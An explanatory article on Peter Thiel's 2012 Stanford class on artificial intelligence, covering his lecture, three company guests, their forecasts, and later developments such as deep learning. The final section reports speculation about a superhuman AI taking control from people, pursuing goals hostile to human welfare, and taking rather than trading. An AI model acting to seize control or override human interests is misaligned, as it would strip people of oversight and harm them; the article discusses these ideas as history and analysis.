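# Peter Thiel's 2012 Stanford class on artificial intelligence ("Deep Thought", CS183 class 17)

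## What was the "Deep Thought" class, and who took part?

"Deep Thought" was the seventeenth session of CS183: Startup, a course that the investor Peter Thiel taught at Stanford University in spring 2012. Thiel lectured on artificial intelligence, covering how wide the range of possible AI might be, whether machines would work alongside people or displace them, and whether a founder or an investor should bet on the field. He then questioned three guests from software companies. Nearly everything known about the session comes from one document, Blake Masters's *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel's CS183* (2012), which Masters, then a Stanford law student, posted on his blog class by class.

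Thiel was 44 at the time. He had co-founded the online payments company PayPal in 1998, and eBay bought it four years later for $1.5 billion. In 2004 he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies and businesses, and that year he also paid $500,000 for about a tenth of Facebook. He launched the venture capital firm Founders Fund in 2005 and was a partner there when he taught the course. Parloff (2014) traces this career in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, a profile for Fortune magazine. The profile also covers the argument Thiel had been making since about 2008 that rapid progress in computing had hidden a slowdown nearly everywhere else, in energy, transport, medicine and space travel.

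He also gave money to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. Some years later it turned to studying the risks of advanced AI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A member of the forum LessWrong shared the class notes there as *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class Stanford*, and introduced Thiel as possibly the institute's main donor and as an investor in Vicarious, one of the companies on the panel. Thiel had also co-founded Palantir, so he had a stake in at least two of the three companies whose people he questioned.

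### The course

Thiel was an unlikely teacher because he had argued publicly that university was a poor bargain for many students, and his foundation had begun paying young people $100,000 each to drop out and start companies. Shih reported for Reuters in *Peter Thiel, university-hater, heads to campus* that Thiel first approached Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer science professor, and then submitted a formal proposal in 2011. The department's curriculum committee debated whether he would use the class to recruit for his own companies, but approved it. Stanford capped enrolment at 250, the capacity of the lecture hall, and the class had a waiting list weeks before the quarter began.

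The course was in the computer science department but covered little computer science. Mehran Sahami, the department's associate chair for education, told The Stanford Daily that it was geared "towards the business of technology rather than the technology itself" (*Faculty, students laud Thiel class*, 2012). This partly explains why the AI session spent more time on recruiting and competition than on algorithms.

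Thiel built the course on a distinction between two kinds of progress. Going "from 1 to n" means copying something that already works, as China might by building the cities, cars and railways that the United States has. He called this globalisation. Going "from 0 to 1" means making something new, and he used the word technology only for that. In an example he gave later, which Parloff quotes, someone who has one typewriter and builds a hundred has gone from 1 to n, while someone who builds a word processor instead has gone from 0 to 1.

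In the first class Thiel set out four theories of where progress of the 0-to-1 kind might lead. In Masters's notes they are:

- convergence, in which the fast growth that began with the industrial revolution slows down and levels off;
- cycles, in which advances give way to retrenchment and people start again;
- collapse, in which some new technology destroys us;
- the singularity, in which technology produces "some AI or intellectual event horizon", a point beyond which nobody can see.

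Thiel thought that people put too much faith in convergence and cycles, and so probably underrated collapse and the singularity. He argued only briefly against cycles, saying it is hard to believe that humanity could lose everything it has learned and have to rediscover it. The notes contain almost no argument against convergence. The list explains why a course on start-ups covered AI, because the singularity was a future made by AI and collapse was a catastrophe caused by some technology. Class 16 covered biotechnology, class 17 covered AI, and class 19, the last, was titled "Stagnation or Singularity?".

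### Masters's notes as a source

Masters was 25 and posted the first notes without asking Thiel. According to Parloff, Masters checked with him only after David Brooks had devoted a New York Times column to the fourth instalment, and Thiel emailed back that he should carry on. By September 2014 the blog had nearly 2.4 million page views from 560,000 visitors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Parloff that every entrepreneur he met had read the notes from start to finish. Thiel and Masters turned the notes into a book, *Zero to One*, which came out that September, and Thiel led the first investment round in a company Masters had founded.

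Far more people read the AI session than attended it, and they read it in Masters's wording. He prefaced the class 17 notes with a warning that errors and omissions were his own, that he had tried to be accurate, and that "this is not a transcript of the conversation". The warning is easy to forget because he wrote the panel discussion as direct speech, with each speaker's name in front of a paragraph. Any sentence that later writers quote from Thiel or a guest at this class is Masters's reconstruction. It is good evidence of the speaker's position but weaker evidence of an exact phrase or number.

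There are some reasons to trust Masters. At the top of his class 3 notes, which reappeared online as *Peter Thiel's CS183* (2022), he explained that he had missed the class because he was on his honeymoon and had worked from two other people's notes. He made no such admission for class 17. One passage can also be checked against other sources. In the notes, Thiel describes an event "last week in Santa Clara" where investors made predictions and the audience voted. He says that everyone agreed with his prediction that biology would become an information science, and that the least popular idea was that all cars would go electric. CNET's *VCs' next big things* (2012) covered the same evening and also reported that the bioinformatics idea was Thiel's most popular and that electric cars lost badly. *Churchill Club Top Ten Tech Trends 2012* (2012), a list of the predictions posted two days after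 the event, gives Thiel's in almost the same words that Masters used.

That event took place on Tuesday 22 May 2012, and the class met the following week, which began on 28 May. The date Masters posted the AI notes is less certain. He posted the notes for the next class, *Peter Thiel's CS183* (2012), on 6 June, so if he posted in order, the AI notes appeared on or shortly before that day.

The text of the notes survives in a copy on GitHub, a site where programmers share files, but that copy lacks the charts. Thiel used them to illustrate gains from trade between people and machines, and to contrast progress that keeps accelerating with progress that hits a ceiling. The surrounding text explains both ideas, but any labels or figures on the charts are gone. Masters ended the notes by recommending "a good blog post" by Prior Knowledge, one of the guest companies, about its chief executive's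 visit to the class. That post no longer seems to be online, which leaves no independent account of what anyone said in the class.

### The three guests

Masters lists three guests. D. Scott Brown co-founded Vicarious, which hoped to build a generally intelligent machine, starting with a vision system modelled on principles of the human brain. Eric Jonas was chief executive of Prior Knowledge, which made statistical software for finding patterns and causes in large data sets. Bob McGrew was director of engineering at Palantir, whose programs help human analysts search data, for example to find terrorists.

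Brown's name hardly appears in later accounts of Vicarious because from August 2012, a couple of months after the class, he went by D. Scott Phoenix. *D. Scott Phoenix*, a biography by Intrinsic, the Alphabet robotics company he joined in 2022, describes him as co-founder and chief executive of Vicarious. The other founder was Dileep George. The venture firm Fifty Years, which later made Phoenix a partner, says he started Vicarious in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, when AI was deeply unpopular with investors. The firm has an obvious interest in telling the story that way, but Jonas made a similar complaint in the class, saying that AI was hard to pitch to venture capitalists because they had expected it to come easily.

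The three companies were at different stages and had different goals. Only Vicarious openly aimed to build a thinking machine. Jonas was willing to talk about that goal, but his company's product was more modest. VentureBeat described it as a "predictive database" called Veritable, meant for software developers without deep training in statistics, and it reached public testing only in July, after the class. McGrew was there to argue that building a machine to replace human judgement was the wrong project, at least for the problems Palantir worked on. Palantir was the only established business of the three, although it had taken three years to find a paying customer.

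Eliezer Yudkowsky was not on the panel, although Thiel supported the Singularity Institute and asked the guests how dangerous AI was. Masters names only Brown, Jonas and McGrew as guests, and the notes for the class don't mention Yudkowsky. All three guests were building products, and none studied the risks of AI for a living.

### Michael Vassar at class 19

Michael Vassar, a past president of the Singularity Institute, spoke at class 19, the final session of the course. He appeared with Sonia Arrison, who writes about longevity, and Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who wants to defeat ageing. Thiel asked all three to describe the technology of the next 30 or 40 years.

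As Masters records it, Vassar answered that if there were a million times as much computing power in 30 years as in 2012, and algorithms were a hundred times as efficient, it would be possible to simulate brains, "and after that, anything goes". A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which over 30 years means one every 18 months. People then associated that pace with Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to become steadily more powerful. Vassar's assumption about algorithms was fairly cautious, since a hundredfold gain over the same period needs an improvement of only about 17 per cent a year.

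He did not think the world could take this for granted. He saw bottlenecks in the way, such as energy, and expected "a lot of turmoil". He also thought the forecast was near the limit of what anyone could foresee. He considered thirty years tractable but not forty, and later in the session he said that the late 2020s might be fairly easy to predict but that it was unusually hard to say anything about 2040. His own figures put brain simulation at about 2042. De Grey was even more sceptical about timing, and thought the date of full "uploading", the transfer of a mind to a computer, was too speculative to discuss in terms of probabilities.

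A student asked whether software might hold everything back, since hardware improved exponentially and software engineering only linearly. Vassar replied that linear gains can carry a field past some hurdle, after which its results feed back into the work and growth becomes exponential for a time. He believed this held for AI, which he called psychology done as engineering. Earlier in the session, Thiel had raised the idea, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, that accelerating progress is a law of nature, and asked why people shouldn't just sit back and watch. Vassar answered that some of what is coming may be bad and that people should work to prevent it. In Masters's account, Vassar didn't discuss the risks of AI further or mention how a machine's goals might go wrong, which was the institute's central question by 2012.

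### Terms, and the order of the session

Thiel and his guests used "strong AI" for a machine with general, human-level intelligence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means much the same and is now the more common term. (Philosophers also use "strong AI" in a sense John Searle introduced in 1980, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, but the class didn't debate that claim.) None of the speakers gave an exact definition, but McGrew came closest by contrasting strong AI with what already existed. He said that self-driving cars, translation programs and image processing were successes at "discrete problems", and that chess was weak AI because it is so well specified. By that contrast, strong AI would be able to handle problems that nobody had specified in advance.

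McGrew described such a machine, in shorthand, as one that could pass a Turing test. In the version the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The test covers only the machine's behaviour, not what goes on inside it. Thiel described the test more loosely, as whether someone can build a machine that behaves as intelligently as a human. He also said that the public had recently become more interested in whether computers could understand feelings.

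Palantir's alternative was "intelligence augmentation", in which software does the heavy computing and a human analyst supplies the concepts and makes the final judgement. The idea came from PayPal's fight against fraud. PayPal had millions of transactions, too many for people to inspect, and the fraudsters kept changing their methods, which defeated any fully automatic system. Having a computer process the transactions and a person make the final check worked better than using either alone.

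The session began with Thiel's lecture, which Masters divides into "The Hugeness of AI", "The Strangeness of AI" and "The Opportunity of AI". Thiel then introduced the three companies and turned to the panel. He asked roughly a dozen questions, and the audience asked six more in between. Only one of Thiel's questions, with a short follow-up, introduced the subject of danger; most of the others were about timing, recruiting, secrecy, competitors and whether the technology had any use yet. He finished with two stories about persistence. One was about Xanadu, a company that tried from 1963 to 1992 to link the world's computers and ran out of money a year before Netscape succeeded. In the other, which he thought was probably apocryphal, Columbus persuaded a mutinous crew to sail on for three more days.

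## How did the speakers expect AI to be built, and how soon?

The three guests disagreed mainly about method. Brown wanted to borrow principles from the brain, Jonas wanted to apply probability theory to large amounts of data, and McGrew thought software would perform best if people did part of the work. None of them proposed training large neural networks on enormous data sets, the method that eventually worked. They were mostly vague about timing. Brown's co-founder, Dileep George, had made the boldest forecast, saying on television the year before that human-like intelligence might be about 15 years away.

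### Vicarious and the brain

Vicarious started with vision because its founders thought that abstract concepts develop from experience of the physical world. In a 2011 Bloomberg television interview, *Scott Brown & Dileep George, Co-Founders, Vicarious Systems*, George said the company would first build a system that understood images as people do, then let it act on its surroundings and learn cause and effect. Higher-level intelligence would build on that knowledge.

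Thiel asked why emulating the brain was the right approach, and Brown replied that Vicarious wasn't emulating it. He compared the company's work to building an aeroplane, where people study wings and lift rather than copy feathers. Vicarious looked for the brain's general principles and used them to narrow the range of designs it had to search. One principle he named was hierarchy, in which a system recognises small parts such as edges and combines them into larger parts and then whole objects. The other was sparse distributed representation, in which a small fraction of a large number of units is active at any time, and the pattern of active units stands for the thing perceived.

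Brown also asked what regularities in the world evolution could have exploited. (Masters wrote "irregularities", but the examples only make sense as regularities.) For example, the pixels that make up a person's body tend to stay together over time, and when the face moves, the eyes and nose move with it. A program with these regularities built in has less to learn. Brown said Vicarious built in only what it could justify as plausible for real humans.

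George explained the method at more length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020. He thought the Blue Brain project, which simulated networks of very detailed model neurons, would fail because it had no theory of what the parts were for, so nobody would know how to debug the simulation if it misbehaved. He compared it to modelling one transistor accurately and then guessing how to wire thousands of them into a microprocessor. He instead took a finding from neuroscience, worked out its role in processing information, and built a model that did the task. For example, when the visual cortex processes a textured triangle on a textured background, it identifies the edges first and then fills in the surface. Vicarious's vision model likewise handled contours and surfaces separately.

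### Did the ferrets see normally?

Someone in the audience doubted that a good vision system would help much with language or hearing. Brown answered that the cortex may use one common circuit for everything. He mainly cited a "recent" experiment in which scientists connected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that processes sound, and said the ferrets "were able to see normally". Jonas added that his co-founder had worked in the MIT laboratory that ran the experiment.

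The main results, from 2000, don't support the word "normally". Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, about as sharply as cells in the visual cortex do. But the cells were laid out more crudely, and the pinwheel patterns they formed were only a quarter as dense as in normal visual cortex.

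In a companion behavioural experiment, the team trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to light and sound. The animals treated light as light even when they had to rely on the rewired pathway. This response disappeared when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, so the cortex had been processing visual information. However, the animals saw fine detail less well through it than through the normal pathway.

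Brown's broader conclusion is harder to judge. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, point out that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require the angle-sensitive cells. They argue that the auditory cortex never took on a new function and was applying a generic computation to a new input. This partly supports Brown, since it implies that the two areas had something in common to begin with. Makin and Krakauer reject the stronger idea that cortex can become whatever its input demands, at any age. The ferret experiment is decent evidence that sensory areas share some basic operations, but its support for a "master algorithm" that would also produce language is weak.

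### CAPTCHAs

Vicarious announced its first public result 17 months after the class. Its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from programs. Researchers count a CAPTCHA scheme as broken if software can solve 1 per cent of them, and Vicarious (2013) reported success rates of up to 90 per cent with relatively little data and computing power. Brown, by then called Phoenix, contrasted this with deep neural networks, which he said relied on "brute force".

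Outsiders were cautious. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 claims that someone had beaten it, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs* noted that the program still failed on the house numbers in Google's newest version.

George, Lehrach and colleagues published the full method four years later in *Science*. *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency* describes a system called a Recursive Cortical Network. It is a generative model, meaning that it represents how an image might have been produced and works backwards from the image to the most likely explanation. It builds letters out of parts and separates them from the background, so it can recognise a letter that is partly hidden or oddly spaced.

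Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that a single model solved 66.6 per cent of Google's reCAPTCHAs and 57.1 per cent of PayPal's. Accuracy reached 90 per cent only when the team tuned a model to one style. The 2013 figure was therefore a best case, though even the lower numbers were far above the 1 per cent threshold. On a benchmark for reading text in photographs, the model beat deep networks while using 300 times less training data. This supported Brown's claim that the right built-in structure greatly reduces the learning needed. Fifty Years also credits Vicarious with beating DeepMind at Atari games, including altered versions meant to test whether the program understood cause and effect. But the company never progressed to language or general reasoning.

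### Bayesian statistics at Prior Knowledge

Jonas thought an intelligent machine should handle data in ways that people don't. His company used Bayesian methods, which start with a probability for each possible explanation of the data (the "prior") and revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose a hospital has a large table of patient records with many blanks. A Bayesian program can consider various ways the columns might depend on one another, give more weight to those that fit the records, and fill in a blank with a range of likely values instead of a single guess. Jonas wanted to find causes as well as patterns, which is harder because two columns can rise and fall together without either affecting the other.

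He gave two reasons for starting in 2012. Companies had far more data than before and needed to do something with it, and Amazon's cloud service let a small firm rent computers instead of building a server farm. He also expected the work to accumulate if the pieces fitted together. People write Android apps without touching the millions of lines of code in the underlying Linux kernel, and he hoped others would build on his systems in the same way.

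### Palantir's analysts, and the argument from chess

McGrew argued that in successes such as translation and image processing, people had specified increasingly complex models and computers had optimised them. He said computers could not come up with a concept when no model existed. Finding terrorists was a good example of this limit because terrorists adapt. Thiel had said when introducing Palantir that a regression on past attacks was a poor guide to the next one, and McGrew said that a machine that found terrorists by itself would have to think like a terrorist.

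Palantir left the concepts to its analysts. McGrew said there was "no one big idea" behind the software. In each field, its engineers watched what analysts had to do and asked which parts the analysts were bad at. These were usually processing a lot of data and remembering the patterns in it.

When Thiel asked McGrew how he would persuade people who favoured full automation, McGrew gave chess as an example. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but McGrew said that decent human players with computers still beat both humans and computers playing alone. He thought that if this was true of chess, it was surely true elsewhere.

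He probably had in mind a story that Kasparov (2010) popularized in *The Chess Master and the Computer*. In a 2005 "freestyle" tournament, where players could use any help they liked, the supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two amateurs running three computers won the event. *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), on the blog The Laboratorium, reproduced Kasparov's conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone.

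One tournament is weak evidence, but Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess statistics, made a larger comparison in 2013 in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He had a strong chess program examine games from all eight events in the main freestyle series, held from 2005 to 2008, and games that computers played alone in the same years. Human-computer teams gave 85 of the best 100 performances, measured by how often they chose the program's preferred move. They did slightly worse than computers alone on two measures of average mistake size. McGrew's claim was therefore defensible for the years before 2009, but not clear-cut.

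It didn't last, as correspondence chess shows. Players have days for each move and may consult any program, so a human contribution should be easiest to see there. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, and in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) he explained how hard winning had become. He took the title with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards blamed programs that use neural networks, and wrote that strong events now regularly end without a win. An anonymous commenter in a Lichess forum thread, *ELO rating*, counted 126 draws and no wins in the next championship. The commenter is a weak source, but the count fits what Edwards describes.

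In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards insisted that his winning ideas were "human inspired and directed" and that programs were still poor at long-term planning when the pawns were locked in place. A run of draws between teams also doesn't show how a team would do against a program alone. But if human ideas still added much, the players who had the best ones would win more often. ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* puts the best programs at about 3600 on the Elo rating scale, and no human has reached 2900. McGrew had described a period when people and machines were close enough in strength to help each other, and he assumed it was a permanent feature of chess.

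### The forecasts

Thiel told the guests that being 5 to 7 years from strong AI was very different from being 15 to 20 years away. The difference clearly matters to an investor, but nobody on the panel said which it was. Jonas's five-year goal was to build machines that find things in data that humans can't, and he hoped the work would help with the big problems of 15 years later. That goal was too loose to test, since ordinary statistical software arguably met it already. Jonas later admitted that nobody knew when strong AI would come, or whether it would. McGrew said a machine that could think like a terrorist was probably 20 years away, or around 2032.

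Thiel said in his lecture that "something like AI" seemed likely within a few years if chips began to double in power faster than every 18 months. The audience at the Santa Clara event had split evenly on whether Moore's law would speed up. Chips didn't start doubling faster, but total spending on computers for AI later grew so fast that the computing power available for training rose much more quickly than the power of any single chip.

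George told Bloomberg that he expected a revolution in robotics in about ten years (around 2021) and, if everything went well, "real human-like intelligence within about 15 years" (by early 2026). The robotics date was too early, but the other was very close. By late 2026 AI systems could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Whether they are "human-like" is still debatable, because they learn from far more text than anyone could read and make mistakes that people wouldn't. They also came from a different research programme than the one George described.

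### Brown's supercomputer

Brown made the only forecast that contained a calculation. If trends held, he said, in 14 years the fastest supercomputer would perform more operations per second than there are neurons in the brains of all living people. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, and about 8.2 billion people were alive in 2026, so the target is

86 × 10⁹ × 8.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

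By the usual measure, Brown was badly wrong. Japan's K computer, the world's fastest when the class met, performed about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. To reach the target by 2026, the record had to double about every ten and a half months. El Capitan, an American machine that led the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2025, performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, nearly 400 times less than the target. At that speed, the record had doubled about every 22 months.

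The TOP500 list, however, ranks machines by arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which physicists need for simulations. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers. Nvidia rates its Blackwell AI chips at roughly 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. By that rating, about 70,000 of them would reach Brown's target, and the largest AI data centres of 2026 have several times that many. Brown was right if those data centres count as supercomputers and 4-bit operations count towards his target.

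Neurons are a poor unit for this anyway, because a neuron isn't an operation. Each one has 1,000 to 10,000 connections, so if it fires about once a second, a single brain handles 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. By that count, the target for all living people becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, and no machine is near it. But the K computer had already passed the figure for one brain by 2012, and it wasn't intelligent. This supports Brown's argument that a supercomputer the size of the moon would do no good on its own, and that people should spend the next 13 years working out which algorithms to run.

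### Waiting for luggage

Thiel then said that people in the 1980s had thought AI was just around the corner, so the problem might be much harder than it looked. When Jonas called his company's work a bet, Thiel compared it to waiting for a suitcase at an airport. The chance that the suitcase will appear goes up with each minute, but if it still hasn't come by some point, the chance "goes way down".

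For example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the airline put the bag on the plane, and that if it did, the bag is equally likely to come out at any time in the next 30 minutes. At the start, the bag has a 3 per cent chance of coming out in any given minute of the 30. After *t* minutes without the bag, the chance that it comes out in the next minute is 0.03 / (1 − 0.03*t*).

| Minutes waited | Chance it comes in the next minute | Chance it comes at all |
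|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 90% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 75% |
| 29 | 23% | 23% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% |

Thiel's description fits the middle column. The right-hand column falls the whole time, so a traveller can reasonably become more hopeful that the bag will arrive in the next minute while becoming less hopeful that it will arrive at all. The sudden drop at the end depends on knowing when the belt will stop. Nobody knows the equivalent time for AI, so decades of failure should have lowered people's confidence gradually, with no point at which they should have given up.

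Jonas replied that human-level intelligence can certainly exist, since creating it takes only "a couple of beers and a careless attitude toward birth control". In the model, this removes most of the 10 per cent chance that AI is impossible, but it doesn't show how long AI will take to build. He also thought the early optimists had been naive, and mentioned a group at MIT who expected to solve AI over one summer in 1972. He or Masters may have had the date wrong, because MIT's well-known summer project was in 1966, and it aimed only to build a large part of a visual system.

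Brown answered that people could have made the same argument against aeroplanes in 1900, after centuries of failure. George used the example too, and told Fridman that The New York Times had predicted in 1900 that flight might take another hundred years. The editorial actually appeared in October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wright brothers' first flight, and suggested one to ten million years, which makes his example stronger. Such stories show that experts can be wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but they can't show that one is near, because people also spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold with chemistry.

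### Deep learning

The breakthrough in AI came a few months after the class. In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in ImageNet, an annual contest for recognising objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, AlexNet failed on about 15 per cent of pictures and the next best entry on about 26 per cent. AlexNet had learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled photographs, without its designers having to define an edge or a surface.

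Each guest had part of the explanation. Jonas was right that data and cheap computing had changed what was possible. Brown was right about hierarchy, which deep networks also have. His hope for one method that would work across the senses looks better now than it did then, because engineers use the transformer, a network design from 2017, for text, images and sound. McGrew's description of people specifying a model and computers optimising it fits AlexNet quite well, except that the network also formed the concepts.

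The ImageNet team paid large numbers of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to label the photographs. Jonas had brought up Mechanical Turk in the class as a sign that the line between computers and people was blurring. McGrew joked in reply that CrowdFlower, a company that sold this sort of labour, was "Palantir's dark twin", because it used humans to make computers better. CrowdFlower's approach was closer to the way AI developed than that of any of the speakers' companies.

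Thiel also worried that software might reach a hidden limit, becoming so complicated that adding code made it worse, as he believed had happened to Microsoft Windows. Deep learning mostly avoids this, because the program that trains a network is fairly short and the complexity is in billions of numbers set during training. Nobody fully understands what those numbers do, so his fear that no one would know what was going on came true in another form.

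Vicarious remained unconvinced by deep learning for years. In a 2017 article, four months after Google researchers introduced the transformer, it warned against treating deep learning's narrow successes as progress towards general intelligence. But George later joined DeepMind, and his page for *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* lists his job there as AGI research. McGrew, the one guest who had argued against trying to build strong AI, joined OpenAI, which was founded to build it and later made ChatGPT. He was its chief research officer when he left in September 2024.

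Jonas became an academic. He had told the class that we understand "surprisingly little about the brain", and in 2017 he and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording published a test of whether the methods of neuroscience were part of the reason. They applied standard methods to a simulated microprocessor, such as disabling its transistors one at a time to see which video games stopped working, and learned very little about how the chip processed information. Fridman asked George about the paper in 2020. George agreed that such methods wouldn't teach even an electrical engineer how a microprocessor works, but he thought the paper was too gloomy. He said that neuroscientists do find useful things, and that somebody has to fit them together into a theory of computation.

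## Did they think AI would replace or endanger people?

Thiel took the dangers of AI more seriously in his lecture than his guests did on the panel. He thought that a machine far better than people at everything might have no use for them, and that people could lose control of it. Brown and Jonas expected a good outcome, and McGrew was mainly concerned with privacy.

### The range of possible minds

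According to *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel’s CS183*, Thiel suggested that computers might be very different from one another and humans much alike, the opposite of what most people think. Human minds are probably a tiny fraction of the minds that evolution could produce, including those of any aliens. Possible AIs vary even more, because engineers, unlike evolution, don't have to work by gradual steps. Evolution made birds, he said, but it can't make a supersonic bird with titanium wings.

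He also imagined a scale of intelligence with a mouse near the bottom, then a stupid person, then Einstein. Thiel saw no reason why the scale should stop just above Einstein, where people tend to place an advanced AI. A mouse might find it easier to understand relativity than we would to understand how a machine further up the scale thinks. He compared AI to God in the Middle Ages and asked whether it would be all-powerful and love us.

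Yudkowsky had made similar points in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He described humanity as a small circle on a map of possible minds, and thought the gap between a village idiot and Einstein was tiny on any scale that covered every kind of mind on it. Thiel had been funding Yudkowsky's institute for six years by the time of the class, so he may well have got the ideas from Yudkowsky.

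The size of the range doesn't show where real AIs will fall within it. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that the set of AIs people can invent might be smaller than the set of human minds. Another replied that those AIs could build further AIs, and so on indefinitely. The leading systems of 2026 are probably less alien than a mind picked at random from Yudkowsky's map, since they learned largely from human writing. They are also hard to place on Thiel's scale because their abilities are uneven.

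### Luddites, Ricardo and the 3,000-fold AI

Thiel described two ways of looking at technologies that put people out of work, such as the plough, the printing press and the cotton gin. In the Luddite paradigm, named after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, machines are bad and people should destroy them before they destroy people. In the Ricardo paradigm, machines free people to do something more valuable. When a factory makes shirts cheaply, some artisans lose their jobs, but those who find other work can afford more shirts.

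The second paradigm rests on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two parties gain from trade when their relative costs differ, even if one of them is better at everything. Thiel thought people and computers could gain a lot from trade because they are good at such different things. But he wondered what would happen if an AI could do "3000x what humans can do across everything". He said people don't trade with monkeys or mice, so the Luddites might have a point in extreme cases.

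Taken literally, his example rules out trade because the AI is better at making everything by the same factor. Suppose there are two goods, A and B. A person can make one of either in an hour, and the AI can make 3,000 of either. Each gives up one A to make one B, so neither gains by trading. The same would be true if the AI were only twice as good at making both.

Real abilities are uneven, so suppose instead that the AI is relatively worse at making B.

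| | A per hour | B per hour | Cost of making one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3 A |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 A |

The person should now make B and trade it to the AI for between one and three A. The person takes an hour to make one B, which saves the AI 3.6 seconds, enough time to make three A. The AI has to give the person at least one A, because the person could have made that much alone, so it gains at most two. It could make two A itself in 2.4 seconds, so if explaining the job and checking the result takes longer than that, the AI is better off without the person.

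Thiel's intuition was therefore reasonable. Ricardo's principle still holds, but the gain is too small to matter to the stronger side. It matters far more to the person, who could earn up to three A for an hour's work instead of one.

Even that might not be enough to live on. Food and housing could become very expensive if the owners of land and electricity earned more by using them for AI. Horses could still pull just as well after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

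Ricardo's argument also assumes that each side respects the other's property. Thiel came close to this problem when he recast the question as a battle over control. He said that most technology gives people more control over the world, and that AI would do the same until it became superhuman, when "we lose control altogether". He imagined a supercomputer in the cloud that calls itself Zeus and throws lightning bolts at people. Such a machine could take things instead of trading for them. But in Masters's account, Thiel never explained why people would lose control. A machine can be much better than people at everything and still do as they ask, so his argument needed a reason to expect its aims to conflict with theirs.

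*Zero to One*, the 2014 book based on the course, is more reassuring. Its chapter on people and machines argues that foreign workers can substitute for workers at home because they have similar abilities and needs, while computers complement people because they are so different. The book compares strong AI to a lottery ticket that could bring utopia or our replacement, but treats replacement as a worry for the 22nd century.

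Thiel was still making this argument in May 2016, when he told the political commentator Bill Kristol that we should fear competitors who are like us, such as a hundred clones of ourselves, and that computers aren't like us (Conversations with Bill Kristol, 2016). He gave the example of translation, where he thought computers were still "extremely far away" from any systematic grasp of what words mean. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks that autumn, and the results improved sharply. If computers complement people only because they can't do certain things, each new ability they gain weakens his argument.

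### What the guests said about danger

When Thiel asked the panel how dangerous AI was, Jonas said he spent much less time thinking about that than about when his company would have positive cash flow. He joked that this was why he planned to name his child John Connor, after the leader of the human resistance to the machines in the *Terminator* films.

His serious answer began with computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires, which he said limits what any AI can do. This is true but not very comforting, because the same limits apply to people, and nothing suggests that human ability is close to them. For example, programs beat every human at ordinary chess, even though perfect play on ever larger boards is provably intractable.

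Jonas then imagined an emulation of a human mind running in a box, an idea he associated with the economist Robin Hanson. He granted that such an intelligence might not care about human welfare and so could be malevolent, but thought there might be serious limits to this. Any worry he had was for the next generation. He later added that there was no reason to believe "the AI we build will be able to build great AI". He also said the people who spent too much time on such questions might not be the ones to build AI.

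Brown treated intelligence as separate from moral intuition, so an AI might predict accurately without being able to judge whether anything was good or bad. He also thought people confuse intelligence with volition, meaning a will of one's own, and that "intelligence without volition is just information". An AI could be an oracle that only reasons about facts, which would make it a neutral tool, as good or bad as whoever used it.

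Thiel concluded that both men thought it would all work out. Brown agreed, but said this wasn't wishful thinking and that his company had to treat its work with the reverence due to "building bombs or super-viruses". He thought a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, was unlikely. He expected big gains in a few areas, then society would adjust, and more gains would follow.

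McGrew instead described a danger that already existed and came from the people using the software, because Palantir wasn't trying to build strong AI. Its software handled sensitive data, which he said could be dangerous even without advanced AI, and the company worked with privacy lawyers and civil liberties advocates to build in safeguards.

### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

The Singularity Institute had moved away from Brown's view years earlier. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily follow human morality. In 2000 the institute's official purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, where "Friendly" meant having goals that are good for people. By 2010 it aimed to develop the theory of safe AI and improve humanity's chances of surviving future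 technology.

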